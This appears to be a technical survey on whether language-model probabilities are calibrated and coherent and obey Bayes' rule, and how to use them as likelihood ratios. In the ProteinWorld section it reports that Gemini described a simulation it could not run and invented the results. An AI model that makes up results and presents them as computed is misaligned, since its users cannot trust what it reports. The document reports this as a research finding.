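| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |

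The result for semantic entropy follows almost from its definition. It measures disagreement among samples, so when every sample gives the same wrong answer, that answer gets the most confident score possible and no right answer can rank above it. The other declines are more informative. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods that read static activations also "fail fundamentally" on these unanimous errors, but the probe's AUROC of 0.79 suggests that the failure is partial.

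Calibration is also harder to transfer when a model repeats the same error across samples. Suppose that when all of a model's samples agree, the answer is right 95% of the time on ordinary trivia but only 40% of the time on questions about popular misconceptions. The calibrated score for unanimous agreement would then be 0.95 on trivia and 0.40 on misconceptions, and we couldn't tell from the agreement alone which to use.

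In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found that models made different kinds of errors on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, despite similar accuracy of between 25% and 30% on both. On TruthfulQA, the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer when the prompt changed. On Med-HALT, changes such as reordering the options altered the answer to more than half the questions but barely affected overall accuracy. The researchers conclude that common methods for detecting errors mostly detect inconsistency.

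A second model can help, because different models often make different errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer, then combined a probe on that model's activations with the original probe. This raised the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that comparing answers with a second model's helped even when the second model was weaker. But to save computation, its method consults the second model only when the first is moderately consistent, so it would miss errors that the first model always repeats.

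A model can answer a question correctly in every sample and still get it wrong when the prompt changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. A score of 1.0 based on the original prompts would have been far too high for the new ones. The model kept its correct answers more often when it also answered related questions correctly, but using that check requires knowing the answers to the related questions.

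### Checks before using a score on new data

The most useful check is to label a small random sample of the new answers and compare their average score with the fraction that are correct. Afrin and Shihab prove that the calibration error is at least as large as the difference between the two. If a probe's average score is 0.60 and 15 of 16 answers are correct, its scores are probably much too low. With 16 labels, the standard error of the accuracy can be as large as 0.125, so the check can reliably detect only large differences. A small difference does not establish calibration, because scores that are too high on some answers may offset scores that are too low on others.

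One can then refit a temperature on the same labels, which helped in most of Afrin and Shihab's transfers. Formally showing that an old calibration map fails takes far more data. Even with 1,024 labels from the new domain, their test identified only 13% of the maps whose calibration error was above 0.10.

With more labels, the user can repeat the comparison within groups chosen in advance, such as subject, language, or whether the reasoning expresses doubt. The user should also check whether the scores achieve a better Brier score than a constant prediction equal to the accuracy in the new domain. Xi and colleagues' probe did not do so on SimpleQA. Answers with very high scores should be checked separately, partly by using a second model, because they include errors that the first model always repeats.

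Two checks need no labels from the new domain. The user can train a classifier to distinguish old questions from new ones, which shows whether they overlap. If the classifier is almost always right, reweighting the old answers will not help. The user can also refit the score several times, each time leaving out one subject and testing on it. These tests indicate how much calibration worsens on an unfamiliar subject, provided the new questions differ from the old ones no more than the old subjects differ from each other.

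## Do the numbers obey the probability axioms and Bayes' rule?

A model's probabilities can match outcomes (calibration) without being consistent with one another (coherence). For example, a model might be asked about a large set of statements, half of them true. When asked whether a statement is true, it always gives 0.5, which is calibrated. When asked in a separate prompt whether the statement is false, it gives 0.9 for half of the statements and 0.1 for the rest. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are false, these answers are calibrated too. But the two probabilities for each statement, which should add up to 1, add up to 1.4 in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

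If the scores for A and not-A are both calibrated, their sums average 1 over the whole set, because the average of a calibrated score equals the frequency of the event, and the frequencies of A and not-A sum to 1. If the average is not 1, at least one of the scores must be miscalibrated, which can be checked without an answer key. An average of 1 proves little, though, since sums that are too high can offset sums that are too low.

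### Sure losses and the nearest coherent numbers

The betting argument from the first section applies to these numbers. If the probabilities of A and not-A are 0.5 and 0.9, a trading program that treats them as fair prices will pay $1.40 for a ticket on each, and exactly one ticket will pay $1. If they are 0.5 and 0.1, the program will sell both tickets for 60 cents and then owe $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities violate the axioms.

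The argument requires the program to both buy and sell bets at its own prices. A model that only answers questions places no bets, but software that acts on its answers can have a similar problem. For example, software that flags every claim to which the model gives a probability above one half may flag both a claim and its negation.

A Dutch book shows that numbers are incoherent without showing by how much. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure incoherence as the distance from the given probabilities q to the nearest coherent set p. With squared distance, this is

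L*(q) = min Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², over all coherent p

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and not-A a probability of 0.9. The nearest coherent pair is 0.3 and 0.7, and the squared distance to it, L*, is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Hess and Levine restate a theorem by Predd and colleagues that if the distance matches a proper scoring rule, the corrected probabilities score better than the original ones by at least L*, whichever events occur. In this example, the total squared error falls by 0.08, from 1.06 to 0.98 if A is true and from 0.26 to 0.18 if A is false.

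However, after the correction, neither score is calibrated. A now has a probability of 0.3, but only 10% of such statements are true. Someone who knew the track record of the two questions would keep the 0.9 and replace the 0.5 with 0.1. That pair has an expected total error of 0.18, compared with 0.26 for the corrected pair and 0.34 for the original one. The correction lowers both numbers by the same amount because it treats them as equally reliable, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer either.

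### An audit of yes-or-no answers

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested the coherence of TypeSafe's Jev, a typed-decision model, and compared it with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Typed-decision models are a recent kind of model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. The paper used both Qwen's token probabilities for "yes" and "no", rescaled to sum to 1, and the probabilities that Qwen stated. Qwen answered without reasoning first.

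The test used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the question was whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was whether passages from medical papers supported a positive, negative or inconclusive answer. For each label X, the researchers asked in separate requests whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. They stated each time that exactly one label applied, so the axioms determine how the probabilities of the answers should be related. The table shows the results for the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

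| Measure | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" favoured both times | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" favoured both times | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. For the label "entailment", the plain statement received 0.11 on average and its negation 0.42, so their sum was 0.47 short of 1. The same model's stated probabilities erred in the opposite direction, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how researchers obtain the probabilities.

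A model that answers close to 0 or 1 can look coherent because its answers leave less room for error. Li and colleagues therefore also compared pairs on which Jev and Qwen's token readout gave similar probabilities to the unnegated statement. On these pairs, the average error was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Jev's error was largest when it was least certain, averaging 0.142 for answers within 0.2 of one half and 0.018 for answers at least 0.4 away. Qwen's token probabilities were about equally incoherent whether they were confident or not.

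The errors were larger with three alternatives. Jev's probabilities for the three labels, asked about one at a time, summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.71. Both models gave "either Y or Z" a lower probability than the sum of their separate probabilities for Y and Z, by 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event here, but their probabilities differed by 0.060 on average for Jev and 0.106 for Qwen's tokens.

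Exactly one of three labels applies, so the average probability of a label should be one third. Jev's average on the yes-or-no questions was 0.380, so those answers were miscalibrated as well as incoherent. A calibration test with only multiple-choice questions would have missed this, because Jev's probabilities for listed options always sum to 1. But they differed from its yes-or-no probabilities for the same labels by 0.091 on average, and rescaling the yes-or-no probabilities to sum to 1 did not reduce the difference. Someone who needs coherent probabilities for a set of alternatives should ask about all of them in one question, and should not combine the answers with answers to questions of another form.

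The results come from one wording of each question and one comparison model. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 1, so the failures of Qwen's token probabilities may not be typical. They also cite an audit in which Jev's errors on negation were no larger than the shifts from rewording a question.

### Probe scores and their nearest coherent system

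Linear probes can also break the axioms, because a probe scores each statement separately. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured how far calibrated probe scores are from coherence. They used 12 post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements contained invented names, such as a city called Norminsk, so the probes gave each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither.

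For pairs of statements P and x, the researchers scored P, x and the sentence "Given x, P". They adopted a logic in which the conditional sentence is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same value as P. Four inequalities then decide whether the nine probabilities are coherent:

- P(conditional true) ≤ P(P true)
- P(conditional false) ≤ P(P false)
- P(x false) ≤ P(conditional neither)
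- P(conditional neither) ≤ P(P neither) + P(x false)

The probability that the conditional sentence is true therefore differs from an ordinary conditional probability, which can be higher than the probability of P alone.

At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four conditions for any model and subject, but most pairs came close. For each pair, Dies and colleagues found the nearest coherent set of probabilities and took the root mean square of the nine changes needed to reach it. The median across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

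These distances may make the scores look more coherent than they are for practical purposes. A root mean square of 0.062 across the nine probabilities would mean a change of 0.19 in one of them if the whole correction fell there. The training labels may also partly explain why the scores are so close to coherent. The researchers labelled the conditional sentences for the probe according to the same three-valued logic, and a probe that predicts coherent labels accurately will give nearly coherent scores. The result is therefore better evidence about what a user can get by fitting a probe than about coherence within the model.

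### Probes trained only for consistency

If coherence is a mark of credence, researchers might find a model's credences by looking for scores that are coherent. Burns, Ye and colleagues had this idea in a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which needs no labels. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe how it works. Each training example is a statement in an affirmed and a negated version, and the probe gives them scores p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

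(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part penalises sums other than 1. Hess and Levine show that this penalty is equivalent to a squared distance from the nearest coherent pair. On its own, it would not penalise a probe that always gave 0.5. The second part discourages this by assigning a loss of 0.25 to scores of 0.5 and 0.5, compared with 0.01 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

Scoring the two versions of a statement 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same loss as scoring them 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss does not distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. It also does not distinguish truth from other properties. For example, if a text mentions a person with opinions of their own, a probe that gives 1 to the version that person would accept and 0 to the other has zero loss, even if the person is always wrong. Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that an arbitrary probe can match the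 loss of any CCS probe. Schouten and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS probes failed in practice when truth was not the most prominent feature of the text.

Probes are particularly weak on negation, although CCS trains on it. Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and probes trained with labels, and found failures on negated versions of their statements even when the training data included negated statements. A low consistency loss on training pairs therefore doesn't ensure that a probe handles negation correctly elsewhere.

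Users can guarantee coherence between a statement and its negation without any special training. Schouten and colleagues score both versions and combine them:

p = ½(1 − p⁻ + p⁺)

Averaging a statement's score with 1 minus its negation's score gives a probability p. Swapping the statement and its negation turns p into 1 − p, so the two probabilities always sum to 1. If the statement scores 0.5 and its negation 0.9, the averages are 0.3 and 0.7, the nearest pair to the original scores that sums to 1. Averaging doesn't make the probabilities of conjunctions coherent, and it can't show whether the scores measure truth.

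Schouten and colleagues also examined how probe scores respond to a premise placed before a statement. "Four children are playing in some water" should raise the probability of "The children are wet", while an unrelated sentence or random characters should leave it unchanged. They tested several kinds of probe on Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The scores generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant ones often changed them too, and some updates were wrong. The researchers also shifted a premise's activations along the direction that a probe measures, and the results suggested that premises affect later statements partly through this direction.

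### Bayes' rule and the order of the text

Putting evidence in a prompt changes a language model's next-token probabilities, but not necessarily as Bayes' rule requires. For a claim c and evidence x, the rule requires P(c)P(x | c) = P(x)P(c | x). In a language model, the left side is the probability of a text with the claim first, the right side is the probability of a text with the evidence first, and the softmax does not guarantee that they are equal.

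Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with token probabilities. In one of their examples, the claims complete the sentence "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." For two claims c₁ and c₂, they computed

expected update = ln[P(x | c₁)/P(x | c₂)]

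observed update = ln[P(c₁ | x)/P(c₂ | x)] − ln[P(c₁)/P(c₂)]

The observed and expected updates should be equal under the odds form of Bayes' rule. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them over many claims and pieces of evidence. Imran and colleagues used 6,460 combinations from ten categories and base models from five families. The table shows some of the results. The slope is the average change in the observed update for each unit of expected update.

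| Model | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models had higher BCCs, and the correlation between BCC and the logarithm of model size was 0.91. But a high BCC does not mean the updates are the right size, because halving every update would leave the BCC unchanged. All the slopes were well below 1. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 3 on average.

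The cause of these small updates is unclear. Imran and colleagues suspect it is related to how improbable the evidence sentences are. Each likelihood is the probability of one exact wording, so it also depends on how the model divides probability among different phrasings. Random errors in the expected update would flatten the slope even if the model responded correctly to the content. The study covers only base models with up to about 15 billion parameters, and Imran and colleagues say that token probabilities may not be a good proxy for beliefs that guide action.

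Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, found a similar regularity in newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. They mostly used probabilities that the models stated for each candidate answer, with token probabilities as a check where these were available. If q is the distribution before the evidence, q̃ the distribution after it, and b a weight that the researchers gave each answer on the basis of the evidence, then approximately

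ln q̃(i) = α(ln q(i) + ln b(i)) + c

This is Bayes' rule when α = 1 and b is the true likelihood. Any other positive α has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule and then temperature scaling with T = 1/α. The equation accounted for about 76% of the variation on average. However, the weights came from sources such as verifiers' scores and the relevance of retrieved documents. These need not be likelihoods, so a good fit does not show that the models weighted the evidence correctly.

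### The martingale test

Another test uses the model's own answers as data, so it needs no outside evidence. Suppose a model answers the same question twice and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 the first time. The second time, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 if its first answer was "yes" and 0.4 if it was "no". Before the first answer, the expected value of the second probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. It would have to be 0.60 for a Bayesian who regards the answers as repeated draws from one unknown source, because anyone who expects their credence to fall should lower it now.

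Probabilities that have no expected drift form a martingale. If θₙ is the distribution over the next answer after n answers, the condition is

E[θₙ₊ₖ | A₁, …, Aₙ] = θₙ for all n and k

Falck, Wang and Holmes applied this test in 2024 to artificial tasks with simple known distributions, such as sequences of random numbers. They found violations and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Such a violation shows that the model does not treat the answers as interchangeable evidence about one fixed quantity. It need not allow a Dutch book, because the model's probabilities for the whole sequence of text still obey the axioms.

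Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, replied with a test on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where they could read the exact token probabilities of the options. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer a question repeatedly, one answer per line. The average distribution drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared.

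Kim and colleagues interpret the settled distribution as the model's underlying belief, but their own accuracy figures make this doubtful. On CommonsenseQA, the settled distribution was right 50% of the time without the five initial answers, compared with 78% when the model answered directly. A stable average is also a weak requirement, because a model could meet it by merely repeating its earlier answers.

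The researchers then trained the model so that its early distributions matched its later ones, which reduced the drift further. With five initial answers in the prompt, the trained model had an ECE of 0.067 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.107 for direct answers from the original model. But reducing drift did not always improve calibration. Adding five initial answers to the original model's prompt reduced drift but raised its ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale condition is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not ensure calibration.

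*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) summarizes another reply, in which Chlon and colleagues found that models are Bayesian only on average over different orders of the same context. A user who gives the model the evidence in only one order cannot rely on that average.

### Within one conversation and across several

In an October 2026 study, Filbry and colleagues ran a broader set of tests. They first tested whether the probabilities that models stated for future events obeyed the axioms. They used ten scenarios of each of three types: an event and its negation, two wordings of the same event, and six thresholds, each harder to meet than the last. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B, an older model without reasoning.

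When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, the answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and type of test. Gemini put the probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 at 35%, and the probability that it would not at 88%. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. An agent with these credences would sell a bet that pays $1 at the 70% threshold for 60 cents, and buy one that pays $1 at the 75% threshold for 80 cents. The agent would lose at least 20 cents, because the bet it bought pays only if the bet it sold does too.

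When the related questions were asked one after another in the same conversation, violations fell to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini and to one of 30 for Gemma. A model with its earlier answer of 35% in context only has to subtract it from 100% to get the probability of the opposite outcome. The low rates therefore show that the models can apply the rules of probability, but not that they had a stable credence before the first question.

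The rates for separate conversations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and sampled answers at temperature 0.7, so even identical questions could have received different numbers. In one pair of supposedly equivalent questions, one asked whether courts would "block" a set of ballot rules and the other asked whether they would "strike down" the rules, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Even so, sums such as 123% are too far from 100% to be explained by rounding.

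### Twenty questions

In the next test, which was about updating, a model tried to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it judged how well each animal on a list of candidates fitted all the answers so far. Filbry and colleagues rescaled these judgements to sum to 1 and treated them as the model's posterior.

For comparison, the model also estimated the likelihood of each answer separately, for example how likely "yes" would be to "Does it swim?" if the animal were an otter. Multiplying these likelihoods gives the posterior implied by the model's separate judgements. The test therefore measures consistency, and a model that is wrong about otters could still pass. Suppose the model gives each of ten answers a probability of 0.9 for one animal and 1 for another. The first animal should end up with only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 times the probability of the second,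 but a model that looks at all ten answers at once may rate both animals a good fit.

The error measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the implied posterior and q is the model's. It is zero when the two agree and very large when the model gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still likely. Without reasoning, all five models tested diverged widely from the implied posteriors after a few questions. With reasoning, the three models that supported it did much better, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

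Some of this gain may come from how the probabilities were obtained rather than from reasoning. Filbry and colleagues used the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for models without reasoning, but stated probabilities for models with reasoning. In the audit by Li and colleagues, switching from token to stated probabilities more than halved Qwen's error on negations, with reasoning off in both cases.

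*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, published by Chen and colleagues in May 2026, reports a related test. According to Filbry and colleagues, it compared a model's posteriors over four fixed hypotheses with the products of the same model's priors and likelihoods. Filbry's version instead lets the set of hypotheses change, adding new animals as the game goes on and removing those with a fit below 0.2. This is more realistic but departs from strict Bayesian updating.

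### ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds with fictional proteins, to test whether models can compute a correct posterior. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein, the distributions of its properties, and the results of experiments. The model then states a probability for every protein. Since all the numbers are in the prompt, there is a correct answer, and knowledge of real proteins doesn't help. The main test had five worlds, each with eight proteins and six experiments. The models stated their probabilities both with and without reasoning, so this comparison is cleaner than in the animal game.

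In one small example, four proteins are equally likely before an experiment measures a property and returns −1.47. For a protein called Xylocorein, the property has a normal distribution with mean −0.78 and variance 0.43, so the density at the measured value is 0.354. For Nebulase, with mean 0.94 and variance 0.81, the density is 0.012. The other two proteins have densities close to zero. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stated 0.643 for Xylocorein and 0.357 for Nebulase. It ranked the two proteins correctly, but its odds were 1.8 to 1 when they should have been 29 to 1. With reasoning, it stated 0.967 for Xylocorein.

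This was typical of the newer models. Without reasoning, they often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while older models did little better than chance. With reasoning, the divergence was close to zero regardless of how many experiments the prompt contained. The remaining mistakes occurred when the model made an arithmetic error or ran out of space.

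The errors also affected how well the models chose experiments. Filbry and colleagues compared each model with a program that updated exactly and chose experiments accordingly. Without reasoning, the models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than the program did, in this test and in the animal game. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program in ProteinWorld.

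A harder version uses distributions for which no exact formula exists. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's posteriors after two experiments in a small example.

| Condition | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 36% | 22% | 16% | 26% |
| Reasoning and Python code | 37% | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| Reasoning only | 10% | 1% | 4% | 85% |
| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% |

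With reasoning alone, Gemini recognised that it needed a simulation, described one that it could not run, and made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance. Later evidence cannot correct a probability of zero, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. With access to Python, the model wrote a program that drew a million samples for each protein, and its answers closely matched the reference. Across the whole test, code brought both the divergence and the loss in performance close to zero.

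These are strong results for stated posteriors when the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods. They do not show that the model's answer-token probabilities follow Bayes' rule, or that the model can supply good likelihoods for evidence about the real world. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models that reason may no longer need external software to compute the updates. In their animal game, one system that used such software had no consistent advantage over prompting the model alone.

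### Training models to update

Reasoning takes time, so researchers have also tried to train models to update correctly without it. Qiu and colleagues developed one method, called Bayesian teaching. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained models this way and examined them in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. In each of the task's five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user preferred. The model has to infer the user's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price.

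Qiu and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma 2 9B. The first learned to imitate the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, including those that turned out to be wrong. The second learned from the user's true choices. On new users, the first version matched the Bayesian program's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the chance level of one third. This measure favours the first version, because it was trained on the program's recommendations. But its mistakes were also more reasonable, in that it was more likely to pick the program's second choice than its third.

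Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the inferred preferences inside the models. Linear probes recovered the Bayesian program's probabilities for each preference more accurately from the version trained on the program's recommendations than from the version trained on true choices. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers blended the models' activations with ones typical of a different preference. A model that used the preference correctly would change its recommendation exactly when the program would. With equal weight given to cases where the recommendation should and should not change, accuracy was 0.77 for the version trained on the program's recommendations and 0.52, close to chance, for the version trained on true choices.

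They also entered the preferences read by the probes into the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the first version, the resulting recommendations agreed with the Bayesian program 86% of the time, only slightly more than the 84% for the model's own answers. For the version trained on true choices, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its activations held useful information that its answers did not fully reflect.

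Better updating does not turn the token probabilities of these recommendations into credences about what the user wants. The Bayesian program recommends a single flight even when the evidence barely favours it, so a model trained to imitate it with the log loss does best by giving that flight a probability of 1. The model's probabilities then estimate which flight the program would recommend. Training on the user's true choices is more suitable in principle, because the log loss is lowest when each flight's probability equals its chance of being the user's choice. The version trained this way probably did worse because a single choice in an early round is weak evidence of what anyone could have inferred by then. Both versions' token probabilities were more concentrated on one flight than the Bayesian program's graded probabilities, so anyone who wanted credences would still have to recalibrate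 them.

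## Can the numbers be used in a Bayesian update carried out outside the model?

A model that updates its own probabilities badly can still supply numbers to a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly and leaves a record that anyone can check. But the program's result is only as good as its inputs, and a 0.9 from a model leads to very different results depending on which term of Bayes' rule it stands for.

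### Prior, likelihood or posterior

Suppose a doctor wants the probability that a patient with a fever has influenza, and a language model supplies the numbers. A number can have one of three roles:

- The prior is the probability of influenza before the doctor considers the fever.
- The likelihoods are the probability of a fever if the patient has influenza and the probability of a fever if the patient does not. The update needs both, because it uses their ratio.
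- The posterior is the probability of influenza given the fever. It already contains the update, so multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio for fever would count the fever twice.

A token probability can fill any of these roles, depending on the prompt. If the prompt only asks "Does the patient have influenza?", the probability of "Yes" is a candidate for the prior. If the prompt also mentions the fever, the probability is a candidate for the posterior. If the prompt states that the patient has influenza and asks about a fever, the probability of "Yes" is a candidate for a likelihood.

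A candidate number may still be unsuitable for the update. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", using the medical term for a prior. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that calibration alone does not solve the problem. Even if the confidence that a patient has influenza is perfectly calibrated, the doctor cannot work out from it how common fever is among people with influenza.

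A recalibrated P(True) or probe output is a posterior, for the reasons given in the first section, so it already includes the base rate of true claims in the recalibration data. To use it where true claims are rarer or more common than in that data, the user first has to remove that base rate.

### Taking the base rate out of a score

Let H be the claim, S its score and π the share of true claims in the calibration data. Bayes' rule for those data is

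P(H | S = s)/P(not H | S = s) = π/(1 − π) × P(S = s | H)/P(S = s | not H)

If the score is calibrated, the left side equals s/(1 − s). Dividing by the prior odds leaves the likelihood ratio:

LR(s) = [s/(1 − s)] / [π/(1 − π)]

For a probe trained on equal numbers of true and false claims, the prior odds are 1, so a calibrated output of 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a user's own prior for a claim is 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, and the posterior is 8.3%. If 90% of the calibration claims were true, the same output would have a ratio of 1 and provide no evidence. If only 10% were true, the ratio would be 81.

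Counting claims gives the same answer. Suppose 45% of true claims and 5% of false ones score about 0.9. If 100 of 10,000 claims are true, 45 true claims and 495 false ones get this score, so 45 of the 540 claims with this score, or 8.3%, are true.

On the log-odds scale the correction is a subtraction. For a calibrated probe,

ln LR = w·h + b − ln(π/(1 − π))

The conversion assumes that only the proportion of true claims changes between the calibration data and the new setting, which is the label shift described earlier. True claims must still get each score as often as before, and so must false claims. If someone has written the new false claims to be convincing, the share of them scoring about 0.9 might rise from 5% to 15%. The likelihood ratio is then 45/15 = 3, and a 1% prior should rise to only 2.9%.

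The likelihood ratio can sometimes be similar across problem sets even when the posterior differs. Ma and colleagues' fits for Llama 3.1 8B recalibrated a P(True) of 0.99 to 0.95 on the easier mathematics problems and 0.71 on the harder ones. Dividing the odds for each of these probabilities by the odds implied by the model's accuracy on that set (82% and 35%) gives likelihood ratios of about 4.1 and 4.5.

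This case is favourable because both sets contain similar word problems. The ratio may not carry over between quite different tasks, such as those in Afrin and Shihab's tests.

The score also has to contain information that the user's prior doesn't. Xi and colleagues' probes mainly detected which questions a model could answer. If a user has already set a low prior because a question is hard, applying the probe's full likelihood ratio would partly count that difficulty twice. The right ratio in this case comes from labelled answers to questions of similar difficulty, and it will usually be closer to 1.

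### Errors that compound

Updating on several pieces of evidence multiplies their likelihood ratios, so it also multiplies the errors in those ratios. Suppose five independent items each have a true ratio of 3. Together they multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises a 1% prior to 71%. If the ratio calculated from the model's scores is 9 for each item, the combined factor is 9⁵ = 59,049 and the posterior is 99.8%.

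The errors accumulate across items. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 3 gives a probability of 0.75 and a ratio of 9 gives 0.90, a difference that a user might tolerate in a single answer. But each item adds ln 3 = 1.1 too much to the log-odds, so the five items together add 5.5 too much.

Token probabilities can be much more extreme than this. *Depth or Description?* (2026) presents a system that chooses what information to gather and takes its likelihoods from the token probabilities of four language models. For one of them, Gemma, 94.7% of these values were below 0.01 or above 0.99. An observation with a probability of 0.99 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under the other has a likelihood ratio of 99. Two such observations would raise a prior of 1% to 99%.

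### The same evidence counted twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent given whether the claim is true. Suppose a user asks a model the same question in two phrasings and each time gets a score of 0.9, calibrated on data with a 50% base rate. Each score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If both scores reflect the same evidence, a user who starts at even odds should still end at 90%, but multiplying the ratios gives odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%.

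Calibrating each score more carefully would not fix this, because each one is already right by itself. The correct combined ratio is

LR(s₁, s₂) = LR(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, H)/P(s₂ | s₁, not H)

The second factor measures what the second score adds once the first is known. It is 1 if the second score always repeats the first. Suppose that, among claims that score 0.9 in the first phrasing, 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones score 0.9 again in the second. The factor is 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, and the posterior is 91.4%.

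Paraphrases are an obvious case, but the same problem arises with two models trained on much the same text, and with five news articles that all rely on one press release.

### Repairing the ratios and their combination

The most direct remedy is to calibrate the likelihood ratios. A researcher collects labelled true and false claims, measures how often each group gets a given score, and divides the frequency among true claims by the frequency among false ones. Platt scaling gives a smooth version of this ratio, in log form, after subtracting the log-odds of the base rate from the log-odds it outputs. In the example with five items, this would replace each 9 with a 3.

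The researcher can account for dependence between scores by fitting one logistic regression with all of them as inputs. If two scores always agree, their weights add up to the weight either would have received alone, so the evidence they share is not counted twice. This requires labelled cases that include all the scores. When the items differ from case to case, as news articles do, it is simpler to group items that share a source and keep one from each group.

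A cruder remedy is to raise every ratio to a power α below 1. A power of ½ happens to correct both examples above, since it reduces each 9 to 3 in the first and the product from 81 to 9 in the second. But no single power suits every case, because five copies of one item would need a power of ⅕, and a single item whose ratio is already accurate needs no correction.

Capping the likelihoods limits the error that any one of them can introduce into the update. If a program restricts every likelihood to the range from 0.02 to 0.98, no likelihood ratio can exceed 49, but the program also understates decisive evidence. A sensible cap depends on how many labelled examples support the extreme scores.

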